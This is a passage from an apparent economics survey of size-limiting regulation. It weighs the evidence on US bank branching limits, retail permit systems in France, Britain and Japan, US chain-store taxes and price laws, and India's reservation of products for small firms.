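Jayaratne and Strahan made a more ambitious claim in an earlier paper, *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (1996). They estimated that allowing statewide branching raised the annual growth of income per person by 0.94 percentage points, or by 0.51 points when they compared states only with others in the same region. Their 1997 article uses 0.51 points as its headline figure, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.97. An extra half point a year would leave incomes about 5 percent higher after a decade. Growth accelerated in 29 of the 35 states that deregulated, relative to states that had not changed their laws. Some gain is plausible if better-run banks put savings into better businesses, but a third of a state's normal growth is a very large effect for a limit on bank branches.

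In a 2002 article, *Did State Bank Branching Deregulation Produce Large Growth Effects?*, the economist Donald Freeman argued that states tended to deregulate when their economies were unusually weak. If so, some of the faster growth afterwards was ordinary recovery. Kroszner and Strahan disagree. They report no evidence that a state's economic conditions predicted its reform, and say that those conditions changed only after the reform.

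*Evaluating the real effect of bank branching deregulation* (Huang 2008) compared 285 pairs of neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where one state had lifted its limits earlier than the other. This is less crude than comparing whole states, because neighboring counties tend to have similar industries and suffer the same droughts and recessions. Of the 23 deregulations between 1975 and 1990 that it examined, only five led to a statistically significant acceleration in growth. This is good evidence against a large gain everywhere, but weaker evidence against a modest one, because each test uses only a few counties and businesses near a border can borrow across it.

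A still more basic criticism is that the regression itself may be unreliable. In *Are two-way fixed-effect difference-in-differences estimates blowing smoke?*, Zdrojewski and Butler (2021) first reproduced the 1996 estimates to two decimal places. They then ran the same regression on cigarette packs sold per person, which bank branches should not affect. The estimated effect of allowing statewide branching was an additional 4.98 packs per person a year, and it was highly statistically significant.

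The regression is flawed because it uses states that deregulated early as a comparison group for those that deregulated later. Suppose one state deregulates in 1979, grows a point faster for some years, and is slipping back to its normal rate by 1988. Another deregulates in 1988 and its growth does not change. Because the first state's growth has fallen by a point, the comparison shows a false gain of one point in the second. If the first state's gain were still building up in 1988, the comparison would show a false loss instead. Zdrojewski and Butler calculate that comparisons with states that had already deregulated make up 61 percent of the weight in the income estimate.

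A newer method, which compares each state only with those that had not yet deregulated, reduces the effect on cigarettes to 0.59 packs and puts the effect on income growth at 0.44 percentage points a year. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The income estimate is close to the 0.51 points that Jayaratne and Strahan found when they compared states within regions. The older method's comparisons with states that had already deregulated had lowered the income estimate. State-level data cannot distinguish a gain of about half a point a year from no gain, though some readers have taken the newer result to mean that branching did nothing for growth.

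The cost estimates are open to the same doubt because they use the same kind of regression and the same reform dates. To support them, Jayaratne and Strahan compared each of 33 states with a control group and found that loan losses fell relative to the group in all but two. But 11 of the 14 states in the control group had allowed branching by 1970, and comparisons with such states produced most of the false effect on cigarettes. Hull's caution about laws that many states had before the data begin applies here too.

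Other evidence does not depend on this regression. The finding that profitable banks gained share faster after reform comes from following the same states over time, although the turmoil in banking during the 1980s might account for part of it. *Branching Out* (Quincy and Xu, 2025) found that branching reforms raised productivity growth in manufacturing, mainly in counties that had few bank deposits per person before the reforms. Comparing adjacent counties across state lines gave similar results. The limits therefore probably protected inefficient banks and raised the price of loans. It remains unsettled whether they also held back whole state economies, and the estimates of nearly a percentage point of growth a year are too high to rely on.

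Beck, Levine and Levkov concluded in *Big Bad Banks?* (2010) that removing the branching limits had narrowed the gap between rich and poor, mostly by raising incomes at the bottom. Their method is open to the same criticism as that of the growth studies. Estimates for 1960 to 2015 that correct for the problem find no effect from allowing statewide branching alone, but a larger income share for the richest 10 percent where states removed both kinds of limit. It would therefore be unwise to defend either the old limits or their repeal by their effects on the poor.

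### Small banks and bank failures

Local banks had a poor safety record in the 1920s and 1930s, although their supporters often claimed they were safer. A one-office bank in a farm town lent to the town's farmers and held their savings. When crop prices fell, the farmers stopped repaying their loans and withdrew their savings at the same time. A bank with branches in several places could cover losses in one with income from another. Kroszner and Strahan review work by the economist Charles Calomiris on the farm crisis of the 1920s in Arizona, Mississippi and South Carolina, which all allowed some branching. He found that banks with branches failed much less often there than banks without them. People seem to have understood the danger a century earlier, when private banks issued paper money, because a new bank's notes traded closer to face value if its state allowed branches.

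Canada had a small number of large banks with branches across the country, and none of them failed during the 1930s. In the United States, almost 8,000 banks closed between 1929 and 1935. Canadian banking differed in other ways, so this contrast alone does not prove the point, but the American comparison of banks within the same state supports the same conclusion.

The failures also undermined the purpose of the limits. Between 1928 and 1940, as thousands of small banks closed or merged into surviving banks and some states relaxed their branching laws, the five-bank share rose from 10 to 17.8 percent, the largest increase in the period before repeal. A rule that keeps firms small can leave them so exposed to local shocks that many fail or merge in a crisis, which increases concentration.

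After the 1930s, however, few banks failed under the restricted system until about 1980. Federal deposit insurance, introduced in 1933, ended most bank runs. Kroszner and Strahan also partly credit the limits themselves. Because the law protected banks from competition, they earned steady profits, and a banker with a profitable local monopoly has a lot to lose from a reckless loan. They add that this protection let inefficient banks dominate, so the stability came with higher prices and worse service for customers. When competition increased in the 1980s, profits fell and failures rose sharply.

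Repeal appears to have made employment growth steadier. After states admitted outside banks, unexpected swings in that growth shrank by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with an average swing of 1 point. Kroszner and Strahan estimated this with the same kind of regression that produced the false result for cigarettes, so the size of the effect is doubtful. But the reasoning behind it is sound, since a bank with offices in several states can keep lending in one where its loans have gone bad.

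The new, larger banks were not necessarily safer than the ones they replaced. Kroszner and Strahan cite 1997 research that found large banks were better diversified than small ones but no less risky, because they used the extra security to make riskier loans and hold less capital.

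## Permission before building: large stores in France, Britain and Japan

France, Britain and Japan all used permit systems to restrain large stores in the late twentieth century. American banking law set out in advance where each bank could not open an office, whereas under a permit system officials decide on one project at a time. A permit law sets a size above which a project needs permission, names the body that grants or refuses it, and usually lets a rejected applicant appeal to a higher authority.

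These systems exempted stores that were already open. They worked like a pace limit, since a new chain and an old one needed the same permit for the same building. Unlike the taxes some American states placed on chain stores, permits raise no revenue. When permits are scarce, the extra income goes to firms that already have stores, or to whoever can influence the decision.

### The French boards

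Hypermarkets, very large self-service stores that sell food and household goods, spread through France from the early 1960s and alarmed small shopkeepers. In December 1973 the French parliament passed the Loi Royer to protect small shops from the "unruly growth of new forms of distribution", as Bertrand and Kramarz recount in *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?* (2002).

Until then a new store had needed only a building permit. The Loi Royer also required a separate approval for any new store with more than 1,500 square meters of sales area (about 16,000 square feet), or 1,000 in towns of under 40,000 people. Extensions and conversions that took a building past the threshold needed approval too. Each of France's 95 départements (administrative districts) had a board that decided on applications there.

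Each board had 20 voting members. Nine represented shopkeepers and craftsmen, two represented consumers, and nine were local politicians, usually mayors. A simple majority could reject a store, so if all nine trade members voted no, they needed only two politicians to reach 11 votes. The consumer members reportedly almost always voted for new stores, so the politicians usually decided. A rejected applicant could appeal to the minister in charge of retailing. Between 1994 and 1998, one in ten approved stores was approved at the national level.

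Applying was slow and expensive. A board took about four months to consider a project, and an approved store still needed a building permit, so Bertrand and Kramarz allow four years between approval and opening. In the 1980s, developers often came under pressure to pay for a new road or a municipal swimming pool to win votes. Parliament passed an anti-corruption law in 1993 to stop this. During the 1990s every application also had to include an impact study.

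Developers submitted 16,278 applications between 1975 and 1998, and the boards approved about 40 percent of them. They approved about 30 percent a year before 1990 and 55 percent afterwards. Boards in some départements approved 10 percent on average, and boards in others approved 70 percent. Boards tended to be lenient in large and prosperous départements and strict in rural ones and those with older populations.

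An approval rate is an imperfect measure of strictness. If a town has room for one more supermarket and the board rejects two chains before approving a third, the approval rate is 33 percent, but the town has as many stores as it would have had without the law. In another town, the board may be so hostile that no chain applies, and the law keeps a store out with no rejections on record. Bertrand and Kramarz found that about 900 of the 2,300 towns with applications for food stores had only one application in 24 years, so repeated attempts at the same opening were probably not the main problem with the measure.

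### Jobs, prices and concentration

Employment in French retailing grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1967 to 1978 and by 0.1 percent from 1979 to 1998. In hotels and restaurants, which also employ many low-wage workers but did not need the boards' approval, annual growth rose from 0.8 to 1.7 percent between the same periods. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives an effect of (0.1 − 0.6) − (1.7 − 0.8) = −1.4 percentage points a year. That is far too large a change to attribute to the boards alone, since much else changed in retailing in those years, and retail job growth slowed in the United States as well.

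The differences between départements offer a better test. Bertrand and Kramarz estimated an equation of this form:

log(retail jobs) = θ × log(floor space approved up to four years earlier) + φ × log(floor space applied for by then) + département effect + year effect + population characteristics

As in the bank-branch equation, the year and département effects remove national shocks and lasting local differences. The estimate of θ is about 0.08, so 1 percent more approved floor space went with 0.08 percent more retail jobs. The same equation shows no effect on hotel and restaurant jobs, which suggests that approvals did not just reflect a healthy local economy.

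Boards might still have approved more stores where they expected shoppers to spend more. Bertrand and Kramarz therefore used voting patterns as an instrument, a factor that shifts the boards' decisions but should have no other effect on retail jobs. Small shopkeepers in France strongly favored the two main center-right parties, and départements with a stronger Socialist vote approved more floor space. Using only the differences in approvals that voting predicts, Bertrand and Kramarz estimated θ at between 0.10 and 0.13. The method would fail if local politicians influenced retail jobs in some other way, but they had little power over taxes and almost none over employment rules.

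Turning this into a number of jobs requires guessing how many stores would have opened without the law. Bertrand and Kramarz give three scenarios, using a θ of 0.1.

| Assumption | Additional approved floor space | Additional jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One more food store in each of 700 towns that turned stores away (food retailing only) | 30% | 3% |
| A strict département (30% approved) becomes a lenient one (50%) | 67% | 7% |
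| Every store that applied opens | 150% | 15% |

These figures multiply the extra floor space by 0.1, which exaggerates the effect of large changes. Applying the equation strictly gives about 5 percent for the second scenario and 10 percent for the third. In the earlier working paper, Bertrand and Kramarz (2001) wrote that retail employment could have been more than 10 percent higher without the regulation. That estimate is therefore near the top of what the published results support, unless the law discouraged many developers from applying.

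Stricter boards were also associated with more concentration among the large food chains. According to the estimates, doubling the approved floor space in a département lowered the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for those chains by about 520 points, from an average of 4,380. Part of this is arithmetic, because the index covers only stores approved since 1975, so a département that approved a single store automatically scores 10,000. But there is also separate evidence that boards shielded chains from each other. An applicant was about 5 percent less likely to win approval if its brand differed from that of a store already approved in the same town. The trade members of the boards included representatives of local supermarkets, which stood to lose more from a rival supermarket than a butcher did.

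Food prices were higher where boards were strict. Bertrand and Kramarz followed about a hundred standard food products from 1994 to 1998 and found that doubling the approved floor space lowered prices by about 1.2 percent. The data cover only five years, and the Loi Galland, a law against selling below cost, changed prices nationwide in the middle of that period. The effect also seems too small to explain the lost jobs by itself. Strict boards may have reduced employment in other ways, for example by keeping out large stores that draw customers to the smaller ones around them.

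The law gave small shops some of the protection it promised. Where boards approved more large stores, a smaller share of retail employees worked in places with fewer than ten workers. Doubling the approved space reduced that share by 1 percentage point in the basic estimate and by 10 points in the estimate that uses voting patterns, so the size of the protection is very uncertain. Meanwhile, the market share of stores over 2,500 square meters rose from 3.6 percent in 1970 to 33 percent in 1997.

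Some observers doubted that the law had slowed the growth of hypermarkets. Burt (1984), in *Hypermarkets in France*, suggested that a drop in openings after 1973 might be due to changing economic conditions and to trends in how retailers organized themselves. This explanation is reasonable for the country as a whole, because the law took effect just as the oil shock ended the postwar boom. It is less convincing for the differences between départements, which shared the same national economy. The boards probably did keep out some stores, but nobody has shown how much of the national slowdown they caused.

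### The gap for pick-up warehouses

France changed the threshold several times. The Loi Raffarin of 1996 lowered it to 300 square meters, so even small supermarkets needed approval, and a law that applied from 2009 raised it to 1,000. By then retailers had found a format that the law did not cover, the *drive*, where customers collect groceries ordered online. A warehouse that serves only these customers has no sales floor, so until 2014 it needed no approval from a board.

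According to Chambolle (2021), *L'émergence des drives en France et l'impact de la loi ALUR*, the chains wanted warehouses because they cut the labor cost of assembling orders. A pick-up point inside an existing store costs €20,000 to €200,000 to set up, but the labor to assemble each order costs 12.5 percent of its value. A warehouse costs €2 million to €5 million but reduces this to 4 or 5 percent, which saves about €400,000 a year on €5 million of orders. The chains Leclerc and Auchan built most of the warehouses and by 2017 took 68 percent of all pick-up revenue.

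In 2014 the ALUR housing and planning law extended the permit requirement to any new or enlarged pick-up service that used at least 20 square meters. Chambolle compared openings of pick-up warehouses with openings of hypermarkets, supermarkets and pick-up points without warehouses, and found that the law cut warehouse openings by about 5 percent. The effect came almost entirely from Leclerc and Auchan. Bonnet, Bouamra and Chambolle add in *The ALUR law and the opening of Drives* that pick-up revenue also grew more slowly at both chains. The comparison may overstate the law's effect, because a chain unable to build a warehouse may have opened a pick-up point inside a store instead, which would add to openings in the comparison group.

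The rule applied to every retailer but held back the two leaders in click-and-collect groceries, so it worked somewhat like a national limit on market share. It may also have left local markets more concentrated than they would otherwise have been. In *Click and Collect Entry Regulation in the Grocery Retail Sector*, Bonnet, Mechemache and colleagues (2025) found that standalone warehouses were more likely to reduce local concentration than those next to an existing store. The law reduced openings of both kinds by about the same amount, and they conclude that it may have harmed competition.

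### Britain: fewer large stores, more small chain shops

In the 1980s the British government let large stores open on the edges of towns with little interference. It reversed this policy in 1993 and, more firmly, in 1996. Under the new approach, which became known as "town centre first", a developer who wanted an out-of-town site had to show that no suitable site was available closer to the center (the sequential test) and that local demand justified the store (the need test). The policy applied to stores above 1,000 square meters. Elected local councils made the decisions, and applicants could appeal to a government minister.

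The stated aim was to "sustain and enhance the vitality and viability" of town centers. Sadun (2014) reports in *Does Planning Regulation Protect Independent Retailers?* that an application for a large store cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and could take up to two years. Permissions for large retail projects fell from about 1,400 a year in 1990–95 to 1,160 a year in 1996–2001. Councils approved about 80 percent of formal applications, because developers discussed a project with them first and dropped it if the response was poor. Sadun therefore measured strictness by the number of approvals in each area instead of the approval rate.

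Between 1998 and 2004, British chains with more than 10,000 employees increased their workforce by 22 percent, but their typical store became much smaller. Meanwhile, the average store of a national chain in the United States, where such limits were rare, grew from 142 to 152 employees. The British chains also opened their new small shops in different places from their large ones. Stores with 28 or fewer employees had more independent shops and fewer outlets of other chains in the same postcode than the chains' bigger stores did.

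To find out whether the councils' decisions caused this, Sadun compared 303 English local authorities. As in France, the right was tougher on large stores, and councils with more Conservative members approved fewer. Sadun used the Conservative share of council seats as the instrument for approvals. For each additional large store approved, job growth two years later changed as follows:

| | Basic estimate | Estimate using council seats |
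|---|---|---|
| Small shops of large chains | −0.65 percentage points | −3.55 points |
| Independent shops | +0.27 points | +1.19 points |

Where councils rejected large stores, the chains' small shops grew faster and the independents did worse. Each authority approved on average 0.44 fewer large stores a year over the period. This lowered independents' job growth by between 0.12 (0.44 × 0.27) and 0.52 (0.44 × 1.19) percentage points a year. Their employment was falling by about 2 percent a year, so the reform accounts for 6 to 26 percent of the decline. An earlier version of the work, Sadun (2008), put the figure at 15 percent.

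The 26 percent figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The estimate behind it is statistically significant only by a loose standard. When Sadun used votes in national elections instead of council seats, the effect on independents fell by more than half and could have been due to chance. Large stores in neighboring authorities also harmed independents, so a council that refused one may have protected shops across the boundary while exposing its own to competition from small chain outlets. Adding up the effects within each authority misses that benefit. Still, Sadun found no evidence that the reform saved independent shops in the places that enforced it most strictly.

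The French boards appear to have protected small shops, but this result is easier to reconcile with the British one because the two studies measured different things. Bertrand and Kramarz counted workers in small workplaces, whoever owned them, so a chain's small outlet could count as a small shop. They also measured these workplaces' share of retail jobs, which falls when a hypermarket hires 200 people even if no small shop closes. Sadun could identify the owner of every store and follow the independents separately. The British law kept stores small without limiting the size of the firms that owned them.

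### Japan: notification and delay

Japan required government approval for new department stores from 1937 to 1947 and again from 1956. The Large-Scale Retail Store Law, passed in 1973 and in force from 1974, replaced this requirement with one based on floor area. *Regulation, Distribution Efficiency, and Retail Density* (Flath 2003) gives the thresholds as 3,000 square meters in the largest cities and 1,500 elsewhere. In 1978 the government lowered the threshold to 500 square meters, so the law also covered many grocery stores.

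Formally, a retailer had to notify the Ministry of International Trade and Industry of its plans, but in practice the notification started a negotiation. The ministry referred the plan to a local panel that included owners of existing shops. The panel proposed "adjustments", which could include reducing floor space, closing earlier or taking more days off. Some panels asked for calligraphy or flower-arranging classes priced below cost. Local governments could add their own conditions. The process typically took two years or more, and by 1984 retailers submitted fewer than 500 applications a year.

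The United States complained in 1989 that the law kept out American consumer goods, and Japan began to relax it. A 1992 revision cut the process to a year and abolished the local committees (Shimotsu 2014, *The Effect of Large-Scale Retailers on Price Level*). The threshold rose to 1,000 square meters in 1994, and in 2000 the *Act on the Measures by Large-Scale Retail Stores* (1998, Japanese Law Translation) replaced the law. Under the new act, a retailer must notify the prefecture and wait eight months before opening. Officials may consider parking, noise and the convenience of residents, but not harm to competing shops.

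The old law kept large stores scarce, but it may not explain why Japan had so many small ones. In the late 1990s Japan had 11 shops for every thousand people, almost twice as many as the United States. Flath used data from other rich countries to fit an equation that estimates the number of shops per person from car ownership, urbanization, the size of the country and the number of trucks. For Japan, the equation predicts 11.7 shops per thousand people, and the actual figure was 11.3. People in small homes with little storage space and no car want a shop nearby regardless of the law.

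Several of the other countries in this comparison, including France, Germany and Italy, also restricted large stores. If such laws raise the number of small shops, the equation already includes some of their effect. Flath's comparison of Japan's 47 prefectures avoids this problem. From 1985 to 1997, the number of large stores below the top size class grew by about 5 percent a year, while the total number of shops fell by 1.1 percent a year. Each 1 percent increase in those stores went with a 0.1 percent fall in the total, so their growth accounts for a little less than half of the decline. Flath estimates that complete deregulation would eventually reduce the number of shops by about 15 percent, a much smaller effect than the law's critics assumed.

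Flath also checked whether existing large stores were extremely profitable, as they should have been if the law had been the only thing holding back large stores. But the Sogo department stores and the MyCal supermarkets went bankrupt in the years around the repeal. A chain can fail for other reasons, such as debt, so the bankruptcies are only weak evidence that permits were not very valuable.

Shoppers paid somewhat higher prices because of Japan's limits on large stores. Shimotsu followed prices in 158 cities from 1977 to 1992. Where large stores' share of retail floor space rose by ten percentage points, prices fell by about 0.3 to 1.3 percent relative to Tokyo. The effect includes both the large stores' own lower prices and price cuts by competing shops. Some estimates are imprecise, and the data leave out large stores that closed before 1992.

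Small retailers seem to have coped with the end of the law better than they had feared. *The Effect of Relaxation of Entry Restrictions for Large-Scale Retailers* (Matsuura and Sugano, 2009) compared similar areas with and without new large stores between 1997 and 2004 and found no harm to small and medium-sized retailers. In the suburbs, their sales and employment rose. However, the study treats the center and suburbs of each city as separate areas. If a suburban mall took customers from shops in the center, the loss would not appear in the suburb's figures, and the center might even be in the comparison group.

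### Town centers, land and car travel

Higher prices and lost jobs are not enough to judge these laws by, because supporters also want to prevent harms that store prices do not reflect. A large store at the edge of town uses open land for parking and brings more traffic. It may also draw away enough customers to close shops in the center, including those that people without cars depend on.

Suppose a new out-of-town store saves each household with a car $5 a week, but the shops in the center then close, which costs each household without a car $15 a week in fares and time. In a town of 1,000 households, 200 of them without cars, drivers gain $4,000 a week and the others lose $3,000. If 300 households have no car, drivers gain $3,500 and the others lose $4,500. The store can succeed in both towns, because drivers do not consider the effect on their neighbors when they choose where to shop.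 A permit board could in principle approve the store in the first town and refuse it in the second, which a fixed limit on size could not do.

The main studies of these laws do not measure this benefit. Bertrand and Kramarz studied jobs, concentration and prices, Shimotsu studied prices, and Sadun deliberately left out the overall effect on welfare. Sadun's results suggest that the British reform achieved part of its stated aim, since the chains opened more shops in central areas. A council that wants a busy high street may count this as a success, even if a chain has replaced the independent grocer. But Sadun could not measure the effect on town centers directly, because reliable maps of their boundaries existed for only a few places.

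Requiring permits may also make shopping take longer. Bertrand and Kramarz point out that with fewer large stores, customers travel farther to reach one and wait longer once inside. They found that women's share of all jobs rose where boards approved more stores, and suggest that easier shopping freed some women to take paid work. They did not measure travel or shopping time, so this is only a possible explanation.

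In Japan, car ownership affected small shops independently of the store law. Flath estimates that 1 percent more cars per person reduced the number of shops by 0.17 percent. Japan requires an expensive inspection of private cars every two years from their third year on the road. This discourages car ownership, so it has probably protected neighborhood shops too, although that was not its purpose.

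Smitka, in *Japan's Retail Revolution*, describes how shopping streets that people had reached on foot or by bicycle then declined or closed as car travel spread, and roadside stores, malls and convenience chains replaced them. Matsuura and Sugano's figures show the same shift between 1997 and 2004, when the number of both large and small stores fell in city centers while the number of large stores grew in the suburbs. The timing suggests that repeal contributed, but rising car ownership and the movement of people to the suburbs would also have favored suburban stores.

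Some Japanese regional governments have since restricted suburban stores of 10,000 square meters or more. But according to the Cabinet Office's *Law Concerning The Measures By Large Scale Retail Stores*, special zones in inner cities simplified the procedure so that new stores could quickly fill sites that large retailers had left empty.

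## Rules that penalize or forbid size: chain-store taxes and India's reserved goods

A large chain can get around a permit system for new buildings by opening many small ones, as the British chains did. Some laws instead apply to the size of the firm. Guner, Ventura and Xu (2008), in *Macroeconomic implications of size-dependent policies*, use "size-dependent" for policies that restrict large establishments or promote small ones. Some of these rules impose a burden that rises as a firm grows. In the 1930s, for example, more than twenty American states taxed chain stores at rates that climbed with the number of stores. Others forbid a firm from doing something once it passes a threshold. India began to bar larger firms from making certain products in 1967.

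### What economists expect such rules to do

In Guner and colleagues' model, people differ in managerial ability, and the most able managers run the largest establishments. Each additional worker a manager hires adds less output, so the best manager does not end up running everything.

A simplified version without capital shows how a size limit can reduce output. Two managers share 100 workers, and one manager is four times as able as the other. If output equals ability^0.2 × workers^0.8, the best division gives the abler manager 80 workers and the other 20, for a total of 54.9 units. If a law forbids any firm to employ more than 50 people, 30 workers move to the less able manager, so that each has 50. Output falls to 53.0 units, about 3 percent less.

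The model also predicts that firms will bunch at the threshold. When Guner and colleagues taxed capital above the amount an average establishment uses, between 4 and 8 percent of establishments in the model used exactly that amount. A 34 percent tax was needed to shrink the average American establishment by 20 percent, close to the gap between the United States and the European Union. At that rate, output fell by 8.1 percent, the number of establishments rose by 23.5 percent, and the share of output produced by the most able fifth of managers fell from 75.4 to 68.5 percent.

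Most of the lost output came from lower investment. When Guner and colleagues held the country's capital stock fixed, output fell by only 0.9 percent. A flat tax on all capital that raised the same revenue would have reduced output by 4.4 percent, so exempting the smaller establishments nearly doubled the loss.

These results apply to size rules strong enough to shrink the average establishment by a fifth, and few rules are that strong. Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the additional regulations that French firms face above 50 employees. They estimate that removing the threshold would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent, and by far less if new firms can enter easily.

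### Taxing the number of stores

American chain stores spread quickly in the 1920s. By 1929 the grocery chain A&P and competitors such as Kroger and Safeway had nearly 40 percent of the grocery market, according to the Corporate Research Project's *Fighting Chains Stores Past and Present*. *The Anti-Chain Store Movement, Localist Ideology* describes opponents who argued that the chains were destroying small towns and that concentrated economic power threatened democratic citizenship. Texas governor James V. Allred asked for a tax on the chains so that local merchants would have a "fair chance of sustaining themselves" during the Depression (*Legislative Messages of Hon. James V. Allred, Governor of Texas 1935-1939*).

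The Texas law charged an annual fee for each store, and the fee rose with the number of stores a chain already had. The court decision *Hurt v. Cooper*, which upheld the tax, lists the rates. The table applies these rates to chains of 5 and 500 stores and omits the fees for a chain's first two stores.

| Stores | Fee for each store | Chain of 5 | Chain of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd to 5th | $25 | $75 | $75 |
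| 6th to 10th | $50 | – | $250 |
| 11th to 20th | $150 | – | $1,500 |
| 21st to 35th | $250 | – | $3,750 |
| 36th to 50th | $500 | – | $7,500 |
| Above 50 | $750 | – | $337,500 |
| Total | | $75 | $350,575 |

The larger chain has 100 times as many stores and pays almost 4,700 times as much tax. The tax also affected chains with fewer than 500 Texas stores. *Safeway Stores, Inc. v. Sheppard* concerned a bill of $102,295, roughly what the schedule charges for 170 stores.

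Louisiana's 1934 tax instead set one rate for all of a chain's stores in the state, based on its total number of stores, including those elsewhere. The rate was $10 a store for chains of up to ten stores and $550 for chains of more than 500. A&P, with 106 of its 15,082 stores in Louisiana, therefore owed $58,300 a year. H. G. Hill, a Louisiana chain with 92 stores, paid $30 a store, or $2,760.

A&P sued over the tax and lost. In *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Grosjean* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a chain's buying power grows with its total number of stores, including those in other states. In 1934 A&P had collected $8.1 million in secret rebates, allowances and brokerage fees, which it demanded from suppliers as a condition of buying from them. That was $530 a store, almost the same as the tax.

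In New Orleans, however, Hill had 87 stores to A&P's 62 and sold more per store. The tax was 18 times as high for the smaller competitor in the city. A legislature worried about national concentration could defend this because A&P was far larger nationally, but in New Orleans the law weakened the main challenger to the leading local chain.

A $550 tax would take half the profit of a grocery store that sold $55,000 of food a year and kept 2 percent. But the states taxed chains on their number of stores, not their sales, so a chain could reduce its bill by running fewer, bigger stores. A Texas chain with more than 60 stores that replaced ten small groceries with one supermarket would have cut its tax by $6,750 a year. A&P closed more than half its stores between the mid-1930s and the early 1940s, while its sales rose. Supermarkets were cheaper to run and would have spread anyway, so the taxes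 probably only sped up the change.

Chains' share of all American retail sales rose from about a fifth in 1929 to a quarter in 1933, then fell back to a little over a fifth by 1939. The timing fits the spread of the taxes, but it also fits the recovery from the Depression, which had given shoppers more reason to look for the lowest price. Independent grocers were also opening supermarkets and buying together by then. The taxes may have contributed to the leveling off, but these figures cannot show how much.

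### Patman's federal tax and the price rules

Time magazine counted 22 states with chain-store taxes when Congress was about to consider a federal one, sponsored by the Texas congressman Wright Patman. His 1938 bill taxed each store at a rate that rose to $1,000 for every store above 500, then multiplied the total by the number of states where the chain operated. A chain with 10,000 stores in 40 states would have owed more than $380 million a year. No grocery chain could have paid this, so the bill in effect ordered such chains to break up. It died in committee after hearings in 1940.

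Patman had more success with a law on prices. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 prohibits a supplier from charging competing stores different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition. A supplier can defend a lower price by showing that the buyer was cheaper to serve or that the price matched a rival's offer. The act also banned brokerage fees paid to buyers that had used no independent broker, such as those A&P had been collecting. In principle, it let chains keep the advantage they gained from lower costs but not the one they gained from bargaining power.

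A chain could respond by making its own products or buying a factory's entire output so that no other store paid a different price for the same goods. A history of chain stores quoted by Gallup concludes that the act neither stopped the chains' growth nor provided "significant help to smaller, independently owned stores."

Supporters of the act point out that the eight largest grocery chains held about a quarter of sales in both 1954 and 1982, and that their share grew only after federal officials had largely stopped enforcing the act. The argument is reasonable, but weaker merger enforcement in the 1980s and computers that made large chains easier to manage may also have contributed to that growth.

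Resale-price laws were meant to stop chains from undercutting small shops. Under state "fair trade" laws, a manufacturer could set a minimum retail price for its brand by agreement with retailers. The Miller-Tydings Act of 1937 exempted these agreements from federal antitrust law, and Congress ended the exemption in 1975.

Suppose a manufacturer fixes the retail price of its toothpaste at 50 cents. Each tube costs an independent druggist 40 cents, including the cost of running the shop, and costs a chain 30. The druggist earns 10 cents a tube, and the chain can't undercut him on that brand. But the chain earns 20 cents a tube and can sell its own brand for 35. Shoppers who want the manufacturer's brand pay for these profits. The rule helps small shops most with goods that have no close substitute.

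France's Loi Galland of 1996 had a similar result. The law tightened an existing ban on selling below cost by defining cost as the price on the supplier's invoice. Suppliers then began to put high prices on their invoices and pay large retailers a rebate later. If a supplier invoiced stores €10 for coffee and later returned €2, the stores could not legally sell it for less than €10, even though it really cost them €8. Supermarkets could no longer undercut each other on that brand, and they kept the rebate.

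The economists Biscourp, Boutin and Vergé found that before the law, store prices were lower where supermarkets faced more local competition. Afterwards this relationship largely disappeared, which suggests that the law raised prices most where competition had been strongest. The law gave small shops some protection from price cuts, but large retailers and the makers of leading brands shared the extra margin. Parliament loosened the rule in 2005 and 2008.

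### India's reserved products

India went further and barred larger firms from some markets. In 1967 the government reserved 47 manufactured products for small firms, and by 1996 the list had grown to more than 1,000 (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, *In With the Big, Out With the Small*, 2017). Officials hoped that small workshops, which used more labor and less machinery, would create jobs for the country's many underemployed workers.

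A firm counted as small if the original cost of its plant and machinery was below a ceiling. The government raised this ceiling several times, to 30 million rupees in 1997, but cut it to 10 million (about $200,000) in 1999. *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors* (García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas, 2014) reports that the cut followed political pressure from the smaller protected firms. So some small firms lobbied against others, as Stigler's theory would predict once the protection was valuable.

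Ten million rupees bought only a small factory. García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas cite an estimate that an efficient shirt factory needs at least 500 sewing machines, while Indian factories supplying the domestic market averaged 20. The list of reserved products was also hard to justify. It included steel tables but not wooden or plastic ones, and cotton and woolen socks but no linen products.

Large firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but only at their existing level of output. A small firm that outgrew the ceiling could apply for a license on the same terms. To expand, a large firm had to promise to export most of its output. India's rules limited the growth of large incumbents, whereas the French store law let existing hypermarkets sell as much as they could. But India's rules also protected those incumbents from new large competitors. In the 1990s, a government committee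 worried that some of them had near-monopolies, since every other producer had to stay small.

After India began to cut its trade barriers in 1991, its reservation policy allowed a form of leakage, because foreign factories of any size could compete with the small firms while new large Indian factories could not.

The committee recommended shortening the list, and in 1997 the government began removing products in significant numbers, a process known as dereservation. It removed 15 products that year, 51 in 2002 and about 100 to 250 a year from 2003 to 2008. The last products came off the list in 2015.

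### Which firms grew after repeal

Because products left the list in different years, Martin and colleagues could use difference-in-differences. They followed manufacturing plants from 2000 to 2007 using a national survey that covered about 30,000 registered plants a year. In 2000, 26 percent of these plants made at least one reserved product. The table shows how much employment and output changed after dereservation, compared with what they would otherwise have been.

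| Plant | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below the ceiling, already making the product | −6% | −6% |
| Below the ceiling, began making it after repeal | +2% (could be chance) | +27% |
| Above the ceiling, already making the product | +4% | +5% |
| Above the ceiling, began making it after repeal | +14% | +17% |

The ceiling had constrained firms. Among incumbents, investment rose most after repeal at plants that had held 9 to 10 million rupees of machinery, just below the limit. These firms had grown as far as the law allowed and then stopped, as the theory of bunching predicts.

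Most other small incumbents lost ground, and the smallest and oldest plants cut the most jobs. The law had therefore protected them, but as a group they had not used that protection to become strong competitors. Small newcomers did much better, although the law had always allowed them to enter. Martin and colleagues suggest that a limit on future growth may have put them off, or that large grandfathered firms had dominated the market. In either case, the reservation had discouraged some of the small firms it was supposed to help.

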